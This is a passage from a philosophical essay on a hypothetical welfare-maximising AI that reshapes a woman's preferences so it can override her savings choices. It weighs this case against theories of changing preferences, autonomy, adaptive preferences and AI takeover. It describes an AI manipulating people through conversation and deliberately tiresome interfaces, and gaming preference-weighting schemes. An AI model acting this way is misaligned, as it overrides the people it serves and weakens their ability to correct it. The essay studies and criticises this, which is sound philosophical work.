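She prefers A in both rows, so A should be better. But she would be indifferent to A if she led it and would like B if she led that, so B is good for her and A isn't. Bykvist gives up the second principle and reads the table diagonally, comparing the 0 with the 6. He supports this with an imagined person who would hate both lives equally while leading A and love both equally while leading B. Going by preferences, the two lives tie, which is hard to believe.

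On this reading, the woman's case favours the AI. If the scores measure how she feels about each life as a whole, she would rate the life she runs herself 0 if she led it, and the managed life 7 if she led that instead. The −6 for her dread of the managed life isn't counted, because it belongs to the version of her who never lives it.

Bykvist isn't defending the AI, though. He assumes the attitudes in the table are already rational and autonomous, which a critic of the reshaping would deny. He also assumes they stay the same throughout a life, and says his proposal does not settle conflicts between attitudes held at different times or cases where new desires are created and then satisfied.

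Bykvist (2022) took up the first of those in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*. He applies the diagonal to periods within one life, so that a period is good for you to the extent that you favour it while living through it. He does not think the value of a life is just the sum of its periods. For example, someone raised in hardship may wish for a fulfilling future and get one. The wish doesn't make her childhood any less bad, but he thinks getting what she always wanted should count for something in her life as a whole. A similar case is an author who falls into a coma just after finishing her great work, which is then published.

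By the same reasoning, the woman's earlier wish to run her later affairs should count towards her life as a whole, although it makes none of her later years worse. If it counts at a fraction *v* of its strength, the plan scores 7 − 15*v* and fails once *v* is above 7/15, or about 0.47. Bykvist leaves the weight open, but suggests that it may depend on how long the person held the attitude, where it came from, how valuable its object is and how closely she is psychologically connected to her earlier self. A maximiser could exploit that last factor, because the more thoroughly it changed her, the weaker the connection would be and the less her earlier objections would count.

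Marina Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that the diagonal appeals to us because we confuse two kinds of attitude to other times. A young person who loves grapes might say she favours having them in old age, even though she knows she will have stopped liking them. She means only that she would enjoy some now. She doesn't care what her older self eats, and it is right to let the older woman decide. But suppose she really objects, today, to her older self's owning a certain ring. If the older woman will own it, something the younger one cares about goes wrong, and Moreno sees no reason to ignore this just because it happens later.

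Moreno then distinguishes how well off the woman is during a period from how good that period is for her. The first depends on all the attitudes she has during the period, including those about other times. The second depends on all her attitudes towards the period, whenever she has them. The loss of control counts against her earlier years on the first measure and her later years on the second, but the total for her life is the same. In the examples, Moreno counts these attitudes at full strength, which would put the plan at 7 − 15 = −8.

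That is enough to block it if her attachment is like the objection to the ring. But if she has only been imagining how much she would hate being managed given her current preferences, her attachment is like the grapes example, and she has given the AI no reason to hold back.

### Taking an average

Perhaps the earlier woman and the later one should both have a say. Richard Pettigrew (2018) proposes this in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He treats a person as a kind of group made up of her past, present and future selves, and recommends choosing by a weighted average of their utilities.

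Pettigrew's main example is about self-direction. Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. Police work leaves very little room for self-direction, which she now values only slightly less than conformity. But people's values tend to adjust to their jobs, and she expects police training to make her value conformity more. Pettigrew supposes that her present self values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5, and that if she joins the police, her future self would value police work at 10. Her values won't change if she takes the conservation job. With weight *α* on her present self, 1 − *α* on her future self and none on her past, joining the police scores 3*α* + 10(1 − *α*), against 5 for conservation, so she should join whenever *α* is below 5/7.

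The same sum for the woman with the savings is −6*α* + 7(1 − *α*), or 7 − 13*α*. The plan beats respecting her choice whenever *α* is below 7/13, about 0.54, so equal weights would favor the plan. Here too, the figures depend on measuring her earlier and later feelings on one scale. Pettigrew examines the standard methods for comparing different people's utilities, finds that none works for the different selves of one person, and proposes a variant of his own.

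Pettigrew also gives past selves' preferences some weight, though not automatically. Roshni's grandmother made sacrifices for her granddaughter's education and always hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let that hope count even after her grandmother's death. Pettigrew compares this with the case of Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up time with friends to study and practise, and then lost interest and turned to physics. She got her place to study physics partly because of that work. He argues that someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves is obliged to give those selves' preferences some weight.

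One might object that the grandmother still had her hopes when she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. He answers that each past self kept her values for as long as she existed. This is some comfort to the reshaped woman's former self, but only if she made the right sort of sacrifice, and the obligation it creates falls on the woman, not the AI.

Pettigrew is writing for people who choose for themselves. When an AI chooses for someone else, the comparison of a person's selves to a group suggests a problem he didn't need to consider. By reshaping the woman, the AI adds a new self to the group, after making sure what that self will prefer.

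Voorhoeve considers weighting each set of preferences by how long a person holds it, but objects with the example of Paul, a struggling artist who has an artist's values for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. The weighted average would imply that evening classes in art appreciation make Paul better off as a banker, although he then sees no value in them. Weights like these would also let an AI raise its plan's score by changing the woman's preferences earlier in her life. If she has forty adult years and the AI waits until thirty of them have passed, *α* is 0.75 and the plan scores −2.75. If it acts after ten, *α* is 0.25 and the plan scores 3.75.

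### A standard that everyone can accept

Voorhoeve asks whether a state could use preference satisfaction as a public standard for comparing how well off its citizens are. He requires that each person be able to recognise in such a standard what she wants for herself, and that it not favour one reasonable view of the good life over another. Preference satisfaction seems to meet both requirements. Richard Arneson, whose version Voorhoeve examines, likened it to an empty basket that each individual fills.

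When preferences change, the standard has to specify which ones count. Using the preferences Paul has at the time gives no weight to his interest, as an artist, in remaining one. If his preferences as an artist are used throughout, his life as a banker is judged by values he no longer holds. Voorhoeve adds that a chance to turn Paul back into an artist would then count as a benefit to him, even though he would hate it as a banker.

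This is the most serious objection to the "before" rule, and it applies to the woman too. Suppose nobody reshapes her, and at seventy she gladly hands her accounts to her daughter. An AI that judges by what she wanted at forty would count this as a heavy loss. It might then try to persuade her to care about control again, since at forty she wanted to go on caring. So although the rule gives the AI no reason to weaken her attachment to control, it can still give the AI a reason to change what she wants.

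Voorhoeve makes an exception for changes caused by coercion, oppression or damage to someone's ability to think. In those cases, he says, we may have reason to keep judging by the earlier preferences. So it could be consistent to distrust the reshaped woman's satisfaction and accept that of the woman who drifted, but this requires an account of which causes discredit a preference, and the idea of preference satisfaction doesn't include one.

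He suggests replacing preferences with a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure and success in one's main endeavours. Because changing values caused the problem, he adds whatever enables people to keep or develop the values they want to have. An AI using this list would count changing what the woman wants as a loss even if she came to welcome it, but it could still decide that a better retirement outweighed that loss.

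### Giving no credit for new satisfactions

The rules so far have differed over whose preferences to use. Christoph Fehige, a German philosopher, instead argues that only frustrated preferences affect how good a world is. On this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, having a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference. This handles the addictive drug case well, because the satisfied cravings are worth nothing and the wish not to be an addict is frustrated.

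Fehige's view helps the woman much less. The AI plans to weaken one of her existing desires so that going against it frustrates her less, not to give her new desires and satisfy them, and Fehige's view counts less frustration as an improvement. Suppose that of the 10 units she gains from higher saving, 5 come from ending the frustration of her hope for a comfortable retirement and 5 from fulfilling it. Suppose also that the AI could delete that hope with a loss of 1 unit.

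| What the AI does | If satisfaction and frustration both count | If only frustration counts |
|---|---|---|
| Respects her choice | −5 | −5 |
| Overrides her as she is | 5 − 15 = −10 | −15 |
| Weakens her attachment to control, then overrides her | 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Deletes her hope for a comfortable retirement | −1 | −1 |

In the first column, the AI does best by carrying out the original plan. In the second, it does best by leaving her savings alone and persuading her to stop wanting a comfortable old age, so she still controls her money but no longer has her reason for wanting more of it. Fehige's view removes the motive for installing new preferences with Zinke's adjustment machine, but not the motive for deleting unsatisfied ones.

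The forum post on replaceability closes this gap. Its central case, adapted from Arneson, is a man with a happy marriage, close friends and a love of philosophy and mountain biking. He is offered a pill that would make him abandon all of it for an obsessive and even happier life of reading about science. He doesn't want to take it, and the post argues that taking it would be worse for him. It uses this case to support its proposal that new attitudes cannot make up for frustrating the ones a person already has. To conclude that the pill would be worse for him, a theory must still count his original attachments as frustrated after the pill has removed them. The post calls such theories *preference-affecting*.

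The woman is protected because her attachment to control still counts at 15 after the AI has weakened it. This puts the plan back at −6, for the same reason as under the "before" rule. The ban on compensation from new desires wouldn't be enough to protect her, since her 10 units come from a hope for retirement that she had all along.

It therefore matters which original attachments count. If we count the ones that exist now, the reference date moves forward as time passes, as it did for Wei Dai's AI. If we count only the ones a person will have whatever anybody does, her attachment to control at seventy is excluded, because she will have it only if the AI leaves her alone. She then has to rely on the attachment she has today, and that helps her only if it is about her life at seventy, like the objection to the ring and unlike the taste for grapes.

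The post also describes a compromise, which its author doesn't favour, that would allow changing someone if the gain in well-being passes some threshold. Such a threshold would do little to restrain an AI that makes many decisions on the woman's behalf. If each decision gains 8 units and changing her loses 1 unit once, the total gain would pass a threshold of 100 at the thirteenth decision.

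## Whether control still matters to people who no longer want it

Under all these rules for choosing among preferences, as under premise 2 of the argument, control has value only because somebody wants it at some time. But the woman might lose something when the AI takes over her savings even if she no longer minds, much as people can lose money they have forgotten they had.

### Nonalienation and sovereignty

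In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) distinguishes two values that are usually both called autonomy. A matter in your own life is nonalienated if its outcome fits your deep commitments, whoever decides it. You have sovereignty over that matter if you have the final say.

He illustrates sovereignty with an example from dinner with his daughter, who worries about his health and sometimes holds on to the salt. He appreciates her concern, but if he insists and she still won't pass it, she violates his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments involves salt.

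Medical cases show that a person's sovereignty and their deep commitments can be violated separately. One patient withholds consent to a blood transfusion only because of an anxiety he doesn't identify with. A doctor who goes ahead violates his sovereignty but not his deep commitments. Another patient is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids the transfusion. If she is conscious and refuses, treating her violates both. If she is unconscious, the doctor overrules no decision of hers, but the treatment still goes against what she cares about most.

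Enoch concludes that what a person *would* agree to can sometimes substitute for her actual agreement where nonalienation is at stake, but never where sovereignty is. If a person has the right to decide about the salt, it doesn't matter that he would decide differently under other conditions. Enoch does allow that someone who corrects an obvious slip in a composer's score may be respecting her sovereignty. But if the composer insists that it isn't a slip, an editor who changes it anyway can claim at most to be serving her deeper commitments.

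Self-reliance may have been one of the woman's deep commitments before her conversations with the AI. If so, overriding her choice then would have violated both sovereignty and nonalienation. After the conversations, she no longer has that commitment, but she still hopes for a comfortable retirement, which the higher saving rate serves. The AI has restored nonalienation by changing her. (Enoch would not accept just any commitment here, since he makes an exception for preferences shaped by injustice.) She still lacks sovereignty, because she would choose the lower rate and the AI sets the higher one.

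The AI could try to fix that too by asking her to sign over control of her money. Now that she sees that control as a chore, she might well agree, and she would keep the final say if she could take it back whenever she liked. Any objection would then have to be about how the AI got her to sign. In the running example, however, she signs nothing, so the plan depends on how little the final say is worth to someone who doesn't want it.

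### What the last word is worth

Control may be worth nothing to people who no longer want it. Enoch leaves open a related idea, that sovereignty (making one's own decisions) matters only because it usually accompanies nonalienation (living in line with one's own commitments). People tend to know their own commitments better than anyone else does, so letting them decide is a good way to make their lives fit those commitments. An AI that knew someone thoroughly could achieve the same fit without letting them decide.

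The rival position is that directing one's own life makes it better whether or not one wants to. Its best-known source is Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which presents the autonomous person as part author of his life, since circumstances and other people also shape much of it. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch adopts this image and holds that an autonomous life is, other things equal, better for being autonomous. He asks readers who doubt this to consider alternatives such as someone who stumbles into a career and never makes it his own, even in retrospect, or a cult member who unthinkingly follows the leader's detailed rules. Neither need be unhappy, and Enoch thinks such lives can contain much of value but still lack something important.

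If he is right, the woman loses something even if she doesn't mind, as she does on an objective list that includes self-direction. The table shows the scores if losing the final say over her savings is a loss of *s* = 8 units, plus however much she minds.

| What the AI does | Score if *g* = 10 | Score if *g* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Respects her choice | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides her as she is | 10 − 15 − 8 = −13 | 20 − 15 − 8 = −3 |
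| Reshapes her, then overrides her | 10 − 2 − 1 − 8 = −1 | 20 − 2 − 1 − 8 = 9 |

This protects her better than a wish not to be changed, because the AI loses *s* with every decision it takes from her but goes against the wish only once. If *s* is 8 or more, no number of decisions worth 10 units each would make the plan worthwhile.

The right-hand column is less reassuring. There the AI changes what she wants and then overrides her, though it would have left her alone if it couldn't change her. The 8 units are subtracted whether or not she minds being overridden, so they don't affect the comparison between overriding her before the change and overriding her after it, and the change still gains the AI 12 units. Giving control a value of its own therefore discourages the AI from overriding her, but does nothing to discourage it from changing what she wants in order to override her.

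The value would discourage the reshaping itself only if it depended partly on how she came by her present attitudes. The philosopher Adam Bales takes this view of autonomy in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), using an example from Alfred Mele in which a dean hypnotises an easygoing graduate student until her psychology matches that of a hardworking one. The two students are now much alike, but it is natural to think that only the one who was hardworking all along is autonomous. If Bales is right, and if the AI's conversations are enough like hypnosis, the woman has lost some autonomy before the AI touches her savings, and *k* should include that loss.

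### The contented slave and the deferential wife

A slave might come to accept his position under a kind master whose orders suit him. If control is good only for people who want it, this man loses nothing by not being free. That is very hard to believe, which is probably the main reason people are drawn to the ideal of authorship.

But slavery involves much more than lacking the final say over one's own decisions. The slave works for his master's profit, his master could turn cruel at any time, and someone captured him or his ancestors. An AI that manages a woman's savings for her own good shares few of these features, so the slavery example shows less about her than it first seems to.

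Bales comes closer to a clean test, although he writes about AI systems that might matter morally. He asks whether it would be wrong to create such systems as willing servants. His imagined servants enjoy their work, could leave at any time and never have to do anything immoral. They have wanted to serve from their first moment, so nobody has overwritten earlier desires. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, partly because their makers would have marked them as subservient. He follows Raz in calling autonomy "in part a social ideal", one that concerns how people stand in relation to each other.

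In a footnote, though, Bales suspects that a creature can still be autonomous if its maker chooses its goals with its flourishing in mind and leaves it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue that flourishing. The woman's case meets only the first of these conditions, since the AI changed her for the sake of her welfare but took away her freedom to decide.

Hill (2012) describes the deferential wife in *Servility and self-respect*, an essay from 1973. She devotes herself entirely to her husband, buying the clothes he prefers and inviting the guests he wants to see. Hill was puzzled because something about such a person seems morally defective, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain.

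Stark (1997) reports in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* that Hill thought someone who fails to value her own moral rights properly violates a duty to herself. Hill (2012) explains in *Self-respect reconsidered* that she may not realise she is everyone else's equal, or may realise it and care too little.

Hill's complaint that the wife neglects a duty is different from the complaint that her life goes badly, since people can neglect a duty and still live well. A welfare maximiser could accept everything Hill says about her without changing any welfare scores. His complaint may not apply to the woman with the savings, who finds managing money tedious but needn't think that her interests count for less than other people's. It would apply if the AI had won her over by persuading her that her interests count for less.

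The wife Hill describes may not lack sovereignty either, since she could presumably buy different clothes tomorrow. Bales thinks her problem is that her desires depend on someone else's, and that a person who always checks what another wants and then aims at that hardly governs herself. The woman still likes spending and hopes for a good retirement. She has wants of her own but not the final say, which makes her more like the slave. So the slave example fits her better, but it's also the one in which it's hardest to tell what we are reacting to. Even without the profit and the cruelty, many people will still feel that the slave has lost something, but anyone who sees only a well-treated man who is happy with his life will find no further argument in the example.

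### Dworkin's endorsement condition

Ronald Dworkin, a legal and political philosopher, held that something good improves a person's life only if that person endorses it. On this view, forcing an atheist to pray doesn't improve his life, even if prayer is valuable, because he sees no value in it.

Dworkin's condition makes much paternalism self-defeating, but it doesn't clearly help the woman. Suppose being in charge of her own affairs is a good. Once the AI has changed her, she no longer endorses being in charge, so under the condition she loses nothing without it. The condition therefore protects people from an intervention only as long as they resist it.

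Dworkin saw this and said that endorsement isn't genuine if someone has hypnotised, brainwashed or frightened a person into it. His general test was whether the method left her less able to judge the merits of the change. It is unclear whether the AI's conversations would pass, because they may leave her reasoning as good as ever and only direct it, month after month, towards one conclusion.

Even if the restriction covers the conversations, it may not cover their effect. The AI didn't have to make her endorse a comfortable retirement, because she already wanted one. It removed her endorsement of running her own affairs. Dworkin could reply that she has to endorse the whole arrangement, including having the AI set the rate. The AI brought about her acceptance of that. If her acceptance doesn't count, neither do her 10 units, and the plan scores −2 − 1 = −3. Otherwise he would need a wider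 restriction that also disregards the loss of an endorsement when it was caused in the wrong way. Her attachment would then still count at 15, and the plan would be back at −6.

### Whether the restriction needs autonomy

*Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) argues that Dworkin concedes too much to paternalism that people come to endorse, and then sets arbitrary limits on which endorsements count. It adds that many convictions are fairly unreflective and that the law inevitably helps to shape them. If so, it will be hard to find convictions that no intervention has influenced, and Dworkin needs a reason to discount some convictions but not others.

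Dworkin's condition is interesting here only if its restriction has some basis other than the value of autonomy in itself, which would be the easiest reason to give. Anyone who thinks autonomy is valuable in itself can already say that the woman loses something when she stops running her life, without appealing to her endorsement.

Perhaps endorsement matters as evidence. If someone tries a way of life and comes to approve of it, her approval is some sign that it suits her. But it is no such sign if the AI would have produced that approval whether or not the life suited her. This explains the restriction well, but it gives up the condition, because endorsement would then only indicate a benefit and not be part of it. An AI with better evidence about what suits her could ignore her endorsement altogether.

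A more promising basis is integrity, the fit between a person's life and her convictions. But the reshaped woman has this fit, so she lacks integrity only if integrity also requires that she brought the fit about herself. Dworkin's later work moves toward this requirement. In *Dworkin's Perfectionism*, McClain and Fleming (2015) quote his principle of authenticity, which gives each person a responsibility to create his own life "through a coherent narrative or style that he himself endorses". This responsibility is very close to Raz's ideal of authorship.

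The case for control need not rely on autonomy. McClain and Fleming point out that Dworkin based his case for rights on limits to the grounds on which a state may act, rather than on personal autonomy. He thought that people can't escape the influence of those around them, but that this influence should come from the free choices of millions, not from a majority imposing its ideas on everyone. A similar limit could forbid a powerful AI to benefit from endorsements it has produced.

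That would be a rule about conduct, but a welfare maximiser considers only results. Dworkin also allowed governments to moralise and encourage as long as they didn't coerce the final decision, and patient conversation might well count as encouragement. So the restriction can be defended as a limit on what the AI may do without assuming that autonomy is good for people, but defending it as a claim about how well the woman's life goes seems to require that assumption.

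### People who give control away

Monks and nuns take vows of obedience. A superior may decide where they live and what work they do for decades, and many of them would say they are better off for it. Raz thought autonomy was essential to a good life mainly in societies like ours, where people are expected to choose their own careers and spouses. He accepted that people elsewhere could live well without much choice. An AI that changed a whole society, not just one woman, might eventually make his ideal irrelevant to the people in it.

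A defender of authorship can reply that the monk chose his order, and Enoch agrees that someone might responsibly choose a much less autonomous life. This reply is convincing for a novice who has just weighed the alternatives. It is less convincing for a man of eighty who hasn't thought about leaving for fifty years, and whose days are just like those of a brother who grew up in the monastery and never considered anything else. If obedience doesn't make the old man's years worse, what matters must be that he himself gave up the final say over his life, not that he has it at each moment.

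Many people let a fund manager run their pension or a spouse plan every holiday, and seem to lose little. This is weaker evidence than it looks that control stops mattering when people no longer want it, because they can usually take the decision back and so still have the final say. It suggests that making decisions has little value for many people, but being able to make them may still matter a good deal.

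The value of having the last word probably varies with the decision. Nobody's life is much worse for going without salt at one dinner. At the other extreme, Enoch thinks sovereignty is tremendously important in sex, where hypothetical consent is not enough, and few people would say the loss disappears if someone has first trained a person not to object. Savings probably fall in between. If the last word about them is worth only 3 units, the plan still scores 4.

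### What would be bad about humans losing power

The same questions arise when an AI takes over decisions for everybody. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that could happen to people. *Domination* is AI systems holding illegitimate power over them, *incapacitation* is people losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity losing its influence over the course of civilisation. Bales mostly sets aside how bad each would be, and he assumes AI systems that don't aim at human flourishing. That assumption doesn't fit a welfare maximiser, which does aim at it, at least by its own measure.

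Some power over people is legitimate and doesn't amount to domination. Bales uses Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their good. A welfare maximiser also uses its power for people's good, and if it can change what they want, it can probably get their consent too. One might object, following the political philosopher Philip Pettit, that the mere ability to control people is a form of domination, even if nobody uses it and whether or not people mind.

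Incapacitation doesn't depend on what someone wants either, since she can lose an ability she never wanted to use. Some researchers have proposed objectives that reward human power directly, which would count this loss whatever people came to want. But the woman could flourish in a life the AI had arranged for her and still be unable to build one herself. Whether that is bad for her depends again on whether shaping one's own life has value in itself.

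Disenfranchisement is harder to explain in terms of authorship. Bales imagines humans running a thriving Earth while AI systems shape the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened, but no individual would have lost much control over her own life, because hardly anyone alive today has a noticeable say in where civilisation is going. Human control is also not always worth keeping. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is quite different from a democratic public losing it.

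Even if control had no value in itself, it would still matter in practice, because an AI's measure of welfare might be wrong and people who still have power could then correct or replace the system. People who have stopped wanting power are less likely to notice the mistake and less inclined to act on it. Anyone deciding whether to build an AI that changes people's wants in this way therefore has a good reason to care about control.

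The AI might also avoid overriding people by changing what they want. In the running example, it left the woman's taste for spending alone, but it could have changed that taste so that she chose the higher rate herself. She would make the final decision, and the result would match her commitments. Bales mentions AI systems that steer civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and prefer. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, though he says it raises similar issues. If the woman has lost anything in this version, the loss must lie in how her taste was changed.

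## Adaptive preferences and whether satisfying them counts

Philosophers and economists have argued since the early 1980s about whether it matters how people came to want what they want. Their usual examples are poor or oppressed people, who may come to want no more than they can get. If satisfying a want formed this way does a person little good, premise 4 of the argument about control is false. A match between her wants and the world would then count for less if it came from changing her wants than if it came from changing the world.

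### The fox and the grapes

A starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, can't reach them, and declares them sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used this fable to raise a problem for utilitarianism, first in *Sour grapes*, his essay in the Sen and Williams collection, and then in the book *Sour Grapes* (1983). A utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from the fox, because the fox thinks they are sour anyway. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he won't get any, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

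Elster called preferences like the fox's "adaptive". Pettigrew (2024) spells out the definition in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*. Someone has an adaptive preference if she has come to favour an available option, perhaps over unavailable ones, precisely because it is available and they aren't. One of his examples is a lesbian in Britain in 2012, two years before same-sex marriage became legal there, who comes to prefer staying unmarried because she can't marry the woman she loves.

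In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton describes the extreme case. If people's preferences adapted to anything, whatever we did would satisfy them, and we couldn't use preference satisfaction to decide what to do. But if every outcome would please people equally once they had adapted to it, an AI maximising preference satisfaction would still choose the outcome that was easiest to adapt them to.

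### Trade-offs, learning and character planning

Suppose an AI manages a whole town's savings. People who let it set their saving rate get a friendly note once a year and have nothing to fill in. People who want to set the rate themselves have to click through forty screens of questions every month. The AI made the screens tiresome on purpose, and after a few years most people no longer want to set their own rate.

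Some residents may not have adapted. Pettigrew describes a gay man in a strict religious community who would rather have a relationship with a woman and keep his community than have one with a man and lose it. He is making a trade-off, and his preference becomes adaptive only if he comes to prefer relationships with women regardless of his place in the community. Likewise, a resident who would love to set her own rate but finds the screens too daunting has made a trade-off. She still wants control as much as before, and an objective that counts preferences would still include her frustration. She has adapted only if she would now rather not choose even if choosing took a single tap.

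Enoch makes a similar point about a teenager whose first choice is to be a composer, her second a philosopher, and her third a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent for music and takes up philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law is not adaptive, because she always had it. She would have an adaptive preference if she also came to prefer philosophy to music, even supposing that she could have been a great composer.

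Preferences that come from learning seem to be more stable than adaptive ones. A resident who tries delegating and discovers how much she enjoys a free evening has found out something about delegating, and she will probably go on enjoying it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that the changes Elster has in mind reverse quickly. When the lost lover or the missed promotion becomes available, we admit that we wanted it all along. So a resident might sincerely say that she wouldn't choose even if it took one tap, and then start choosing within a week of the screens disappearing. If so, the AI has a continuing reason not to simplify the screens, because people's contentment depends on the screens staying complicated.

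Elster also distinguished adaptation from what he called character planning, in which a person recognises the limits on her options and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He thought character planning could be autonomous in a way that adaptation is not. But both begin with limited options and end with preferences that fit them, so he needed to say exactly how they differ.

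Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster's book and rejects them all:

- Adaptation is a purely causal process. But presumably planning has causes too.
- Adaptation happens unconsciously. But so does getting hungry, and nobody's autonomy suffers from wanting dinner.
- In planning, higher-order preferences shape lower-order ones, whereas blind drives produce adaptation. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing has taught her to want only obedient desires, and who therefore suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Her higher-order preference may itself be an adaptation to the few options she has.

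### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn thinks Elster was nearly right about the unconscious. On his view, the explanation for a person's preference undermines her autonomy if it would no longer explain the preference once she knew about it. Merely happening to be unaware of the explanation isn't enough. He calls this covert influence. In an example he takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. They may think they want it because ice cream is delicious. Once someone tells them about the adverts, they either find their own reasons for wanting it or disown the craving, and in neither case do the adverts alone still explain a preference they sincerely hold. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because he couldn't reach them.

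This lets Colburn distinguish the two processes clearly, since adaptation always depends on concealment and planning never does. In a footnote he allows that someone might openly decide to change and then hire an expert in covert methods to carry it out. A woman who asked an AI to make her stop fretting about money, by whatever means worked, would be doing that.

If the townspeople learned what the forty screens were for, some would be indignant and want their choice back. Others might say that they like having their evenings free, and from then on they would have a reason of their own. Colburn's condition therefore rules out methods that fail when people know about them, but it doesn't stop an AI from changing what people want. An AI that announced, "I am going to talk you out of caring about this," and then succeeded would satisfy the condition. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert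 influence is necessary for independence, and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner disputes even the weaker claim, replying in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) that Colburn's argument fails to establish that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. An example of Breakey's suggests why someone might say so, though it involves coercion rather than concealment. Amy's parents hoped to get rich from her tennis and forced her to practise throughout her childhood. Now grown up and free of them, she loves the game, and banning her from playing would be a real loss to her. Satisfying her preference still seems to be good for her, even though she came by it in a bad way.

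Enoch instead thinks the fox's problem is one of rationality. Good reasons for wanting something are normally about the thing itself. If someone pays you to believe that the number of stars is even, or to want a saucer of mud, the money is a reason to be in that state of mind, but it isn't evidence about the stars and doesn't make mud desirable. Adaptive preferences often rest on reasons of this sort, because people form them when wanting the alternative hurts. Similarly, an AI may be right to suggest that the woman would be happier if she stopped minding about her savings, but that doesn't show that running her own affairs is any less worthwhile. Enoch adds that adapting can still be sensible overall, and that a preference formed for the wrong kind of reason can be just as much one's own.

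### Contentment among the deprived

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum came to the subject from the study of poverty, and they worry about what governments infer from people's contentment. If a woman who has never had enough to eat or any schooling says she is satisfied, a government that aims at satisfaction has no reason to help her. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, which they call capabilities, rather than by how satisfied they say they are.

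Breakey doubts that their examples involve changed preferences. Nussbaum writes about Vasanti, an Indian woman in an abusive marriage, who seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Vasanti put up with the abuse but still hated it. Breakey calls this resignation, in which a person stops acting on her wants, though she still has them, because she has learned that nothing she does helps or that what she wants doesn't matter.

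The distinction matters for the AI because a resigned person complains little and so can look content. Under premise 1, her loss is as large as ever, since the world still fails to match what she wants. But an AI that estimated preferences from behaviour could easily mistake resignation for a weaker attachment to control, and record a gain that never happened. Breakey suggests that people may be unable to adapt to widespread powerlessness, because they respond to it by giving up rather than by ceasing to want control. If that is right, premise 3 is harder to satisfy than it looks, at least for an AI that relies on pressure. The point applies less to an AI that could alter the preference directly.

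Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women's empowerment in poor countries, thinks it is risky to call adaptive preferences failures of autonomy, because development workers may then feel entitled to ignore what deprived people tell them. She defines adaptive preferences as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and that we have reason to think people would revise after scrutiny and in better conditions. Her view of flourishing leaves room for cultural differences, and she assumes that people generally want to flourish.

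One can test the last part of her definition by giving some of the townspeople a one-tap way to set their own saving rate and seeing whether they use it over a year. The first part is harder to apply to them, because people can flourish while someone else sets their saving rate, as a good pension fund does. If the AI also made their decisions about careers, friendships and medical care, the loss would be much easier to see, even though no single step might count as a threat to basic flourishing.

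### In defence of adapting

Everybody adapts their desires to what is possible, and Nussbaum points out that children who wish they could fly are better off when they get over it. Breakey treats adaptation as a skill, which he traces to the Stoics and Epicureans. If a desire has little chance of success and pursuing it makes you miserable, it is often wise to stop wanting the thing, and you can do so without making the fox's mistake of deciding that nobody should want it. People can do this without years of Stoic exercises. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs and tells herself to get over him is already shaping her own ends to some extent.

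Bruckner's test, as Breakey reports it, is whether a person would endorse the preference if she examined it. She need not have acquired the preference autonomously, as long as she could autonomously *retain* it. Amy's love of tennis passes this test. Breakey thinks that most sensible adaptations will pass too, since nearly everyone cares about being happy, but that adaptations based on mistakes may not. Bruckner concedes that not every kind of reflection is enough, since people can endorse all sorts of irrational things, and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

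An AI that can remove higher-order preferences can easily pass a test like this, because it can remove whatever would have led the woman to object when she reflects on her new indifference. Reflection is a real check for the people Bruckner had in mind, whose circumstances had changed one or two of their wants and left the rest of their outlook intact.

*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dorsey 2017) questions whether the category is useful. Dorsey takes no stand on whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it isn't because the preferences are adaptive. The examples so far fit this quite well. The music lover and the starving wife have both adapted, but only the wife's case worries us, and hunger and injustice seem to explain why. On Dorsey's view, someone who objects to what the AI does to the woman should say directly what is wrong with it and stop asking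 whether her new preference is adaptive. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptive preferences do involve a distinctive mistake, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. For example, the woman may always have valued "independence", meaning that she decided things for herself. She might be making this mistake if she now said that the AI gave her independence because she no longer had to think about money.

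### Enoch's injustice criterion

Enoch accepts that most adaptive preferences are harmless and tries to identify the ones that aren't. His main example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She wants to do this and approves of wanting it, at every level of her hierarchy of preferences. An account of autonomy based on the absence of inner conflict therefore has to count her as fully autonomous, which Enoch thinks gets things backwards.

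He also denies that the problem is what she wants. A woman in an equal society might eat less purely out of love for her husband, and that needn't be a failure of autonomy. Someone could also use unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, and the good ones would still not be fully that person's own. An AI that gives the woman a sensible attitude to saving is an example. He is also dissatisfied with lists of suspect causes, such as coercion and manipulation, because these causes are hard to define without moral terms and a list doesn't explain why its items belong together.

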